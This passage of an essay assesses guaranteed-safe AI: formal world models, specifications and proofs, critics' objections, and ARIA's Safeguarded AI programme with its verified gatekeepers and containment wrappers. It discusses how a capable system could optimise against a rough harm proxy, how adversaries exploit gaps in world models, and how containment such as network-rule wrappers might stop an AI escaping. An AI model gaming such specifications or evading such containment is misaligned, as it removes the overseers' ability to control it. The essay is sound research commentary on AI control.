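For a controller that acts once a second, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this gives a lower bound of about 92% for a day and 7% for a month. An error in the model needn't cause an accident. Still, $\varepsilon$ has to be extremely small to keep the bound high over long periods, and its value comes from experience with the model, not from a proof.

Defenders point out that engineers already rely on approximate models for structures that stand for a century. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory has since brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Critics have a strong reply, which is that rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule in the handbook and exploit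 something the handbook leaves out. A proof that the design follows the rules would be valid, but the bridge would still collapse. The consumer can infer little from an $\varepsilon$ measured on honest designs when a designer is searching for the model's mistakes.

### Cells and people

Formal models match the world least well in the areas where the worst harms would occur. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the request for such an AI as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple bacterial cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection lasts for days or years.

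A proof doesn't always need a simulation, as defenders rightly say. For a weight on a spring, with $m\ddot{x} = -kx$ and speed $v = \dot{x}$, the energy $E = \tfrac12 mv^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2$ never changes, because

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v\,(m\ddot{x} + kx) = 0.$$

So the weight never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre, and we can show this without computing its path. Barrier functions for cars work in a similar way. But both methods require knowing the equation that governs the system, and nobody knows that equation for the effect of a new virus on a person.

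Defenders have also reduced what must be proved about the DNA machine. It would only have to refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has judged the sequence safe. This is a good specification, and the machine can meet it without assessing any biology. The signing body must do that instead, so the certificate no longer shows that the sequence is harmless. In Tegmark and Omohundro's more ambitious original scenario, design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans.

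For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and proving safety for each, without predicting which one the person will choose. But if the list includes everything a person could do, a recipe that calls for a sharp knife counts as unsafe, because a reader could use the knife to attack someone. Excluding violent acts requires a judgement about how people behave, which the method was meant to avoid.

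Proponents of such certificates also argue that if the AI systems people fear most are possible, namely those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. I don't find this convincing. A guarantee requires a model that covers every plan an AI might propose, and the AI could have a good enough model for one harmful plan long before anyone has such a model. Its knowledge might also be in a form that no verifier can use.

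### Missing measurements

Even a perfect theory needs data about the present state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Critics think this problem deserves more than a footnote. In 2024, a team at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would need over a million petabytes.

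The published reply is to infer the missing facts from observations and allow generously for what remains unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a trusted backup if observations stop fitting the world model. The certificate can also be limited to a short period, so that small errors have less time to grow. This is sensible for a car or a chemical plant, where a backup can still prevent the harm, but no backup can do that once a virus has left the laboratory.

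### Harm without a definition

A certificate needs a formal claim, which is hardest to state for large general-purpose models, a difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what a black-box model believes. People also disagree about what harm is. A definition of misinformation can't depend on truth alone, since a genuine photograph misleads when someone attaches the wrong date to it.

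A simpler stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match human judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises against the stand-in. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem.

They offer several replies:

- A specification can be stricter than necessary. A system that may not affect anything outside its box is safe in this respect, though it may not be much use.
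- A requirement on the whole system can be easier to state than one on its parts, as with the car that has to keep its distance.
- AI can help to write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate definitions of harm disagree. People would still have to decide those cases.
- Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for.

A rough specification weakens a proof more than it weakens training. Training with a rough objective can still produce an assistant that behaves well most of the time, and its developers can correct it when it doesn't. But a proof covers only the formula it was given, so it guarantees nothing about behavior that the formula fails to capture.

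Tegmark and Omohundro say that easier specifications are worth proving before anyone tries to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". One example is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

### A power grid and an assistant

Consider an AI that controls the reserves of a power grid. The grid runs at 50 hertz, and the specification is that the frequency never falls below 49.5. When a power station fails, the spinning machines in the other stations slow down and the frequency drops, at first by

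$$\frac{50\,\ell}{2H} \text{ hertz per second.}$$

Here $\ell$ is the missing share of the power, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the full load. If the largest station provides 4% of the power and $H$ is 5 seconds, losing that station makes the frequency fall by 0.2 hertz per second and reach the limit after 2.5 seconds. In this simple model, a plan is safe if enough reserve to replace the station always arrives before then.

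If the reserve takes 2.2 seconds, the frequency falls to 49.56 Hz and the plan passes. But on a windy night fewer heavy machines are spinning, and $H$ might be 4. The frequency would then fall to 49.45 Hz, and the certificate would not apply because it assumed a different $H$. The consumer can instead demand a proof for every $H$ of at least 4, which requires the reserve to arrive within 2 seconds. The grid models with these values of $H$ form the set $\mathcal{M}$ of world models, and covering them all costs some money for faster reserves.

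For the grid, the premise about undefined harm fails because harm can be defined by a numerical limit, 49.5 hertz. The premise about data mostly fails as well, since operators measure their grids all the time. Nobody has to predict exact electricity demand if the proof covers every demand within a range. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on whether the world model includes the failures that will actually happen. If the model allows for only one station failing and two fail together, the certificate doesn't apply, and an attacker who knows the model would try to cause such a failure.

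A general-purpose assistant answers any question and writes any text. For example, a woman might ask it for a letter persuading her elderly father to sell his house. She may be worried about him using the stairs, or she may want the money. The same letter could be kind in the first case and manipulative in the second, and the verifier can't distinguish the two because it is given only the request and the letter.

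More data about the father would help a person judge the case, but it wouldn't produce a formal definition of manipulation. Without that definition, verification fails here however accurate the world model is. If people agreed on a definition, the verifier would then also need a model of the father, and the critics' other premises would apply.

Some parts of the assistant's behaviour are easier to certify. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an AGI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", but these are different kinds of requirement. "Never escapes" can be restated as a rule about which network connections a computer permits, and a verified wrapper can enforce that rule whatever the assistant does. "Never lies" would need a definition of lying and a way to find out what the assistant believes.

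Even for actions inside computers, the wrapper's proof can't rule out harm to software whose code is missing from the world model. If the assistant may query other people's databases, for example, some sequence of ordinary queries could trigger an unknown bug in one of them. Proving that a program can't harm anything else is therefore much harder than proving that it can't be attacked.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

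The largest attempt described in these debates to put the plan into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. ARIA's page for the programme gave its budget as £59 million in April 2025. The programme, initially led by Dalrymple, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified system between the AI and the world.

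The original plan had three parts, for tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part shortly before the application deadline. In November 2025, it explained that the programme's leadership now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, and thought it more likely than not that no team would be worth funding (ARIA, 2025).

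Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken over from Dalrymple. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million for machine learning to the tools and gives up part of the original aim. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Formal verification has already worked against determined attackers in software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military programme in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

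Work on power grids is still planned for later. Ammann thinks a direct proof about a neural network controlling a grid may not be feasible, and suggests using learned certificates instead, like the barrier functions for cars and robots.

The thesis treats another of the critics' objections as an open problem. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the physical machine in front of them, which might be wired differently or contain a hidden switch. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a distant server, though cryptographic proofs of which model ran would help. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to solve the problem with hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys. Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question, and that adapting existing methods for this purpose requires further work.

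The May 2026 thesis reports no finished system with the kind of guarantee planned in 2024. Ammann describes convincing demonstrations as a goal to meet before the programme ends in late 2027. In August 2026, ARIA was still inviting applications for funding, to be reviewed every quarter, and expected to approve only a small number. The lack of results is not evidence that the plan can't work, because the tools are unfinished and most efforts to apply them have barely begun. But by retreating from gatekeepers to secure software, the programme has moved closer to what its critics had considered feasible.

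### What cheaper proofs have changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that fully automatic code verification was still missing and that they hoped it would arrive soon. Vericoding and the proof for Keel show that they were right about the direction of progress, and ARIA's decision to stop paying for such skills suggests that those skills developed quickly.

The critics mostly expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help with models, measurements and definitions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. It also argues that people who use only verified tools will lose out to people who use generally capable AI. For ordinary software, easier proofs weaken that last argument, because a guarantee may soon take little extra work, but they don't help with the letter to the father.

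In her thesis, Ammann comes close to agreeing with the critics on this point. She writes that as proofs become easier to find, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore spends part of its money on tools that help people read specifications, look for hidden assumptions and find counterexamples before they rely on a proof.

AI will presumably write many of those specifications and world models too, and a proof checker can't detect when a world model of the grid omits a type of failure. Ammann lists as open questions how much of the programme's benefit depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable, and whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
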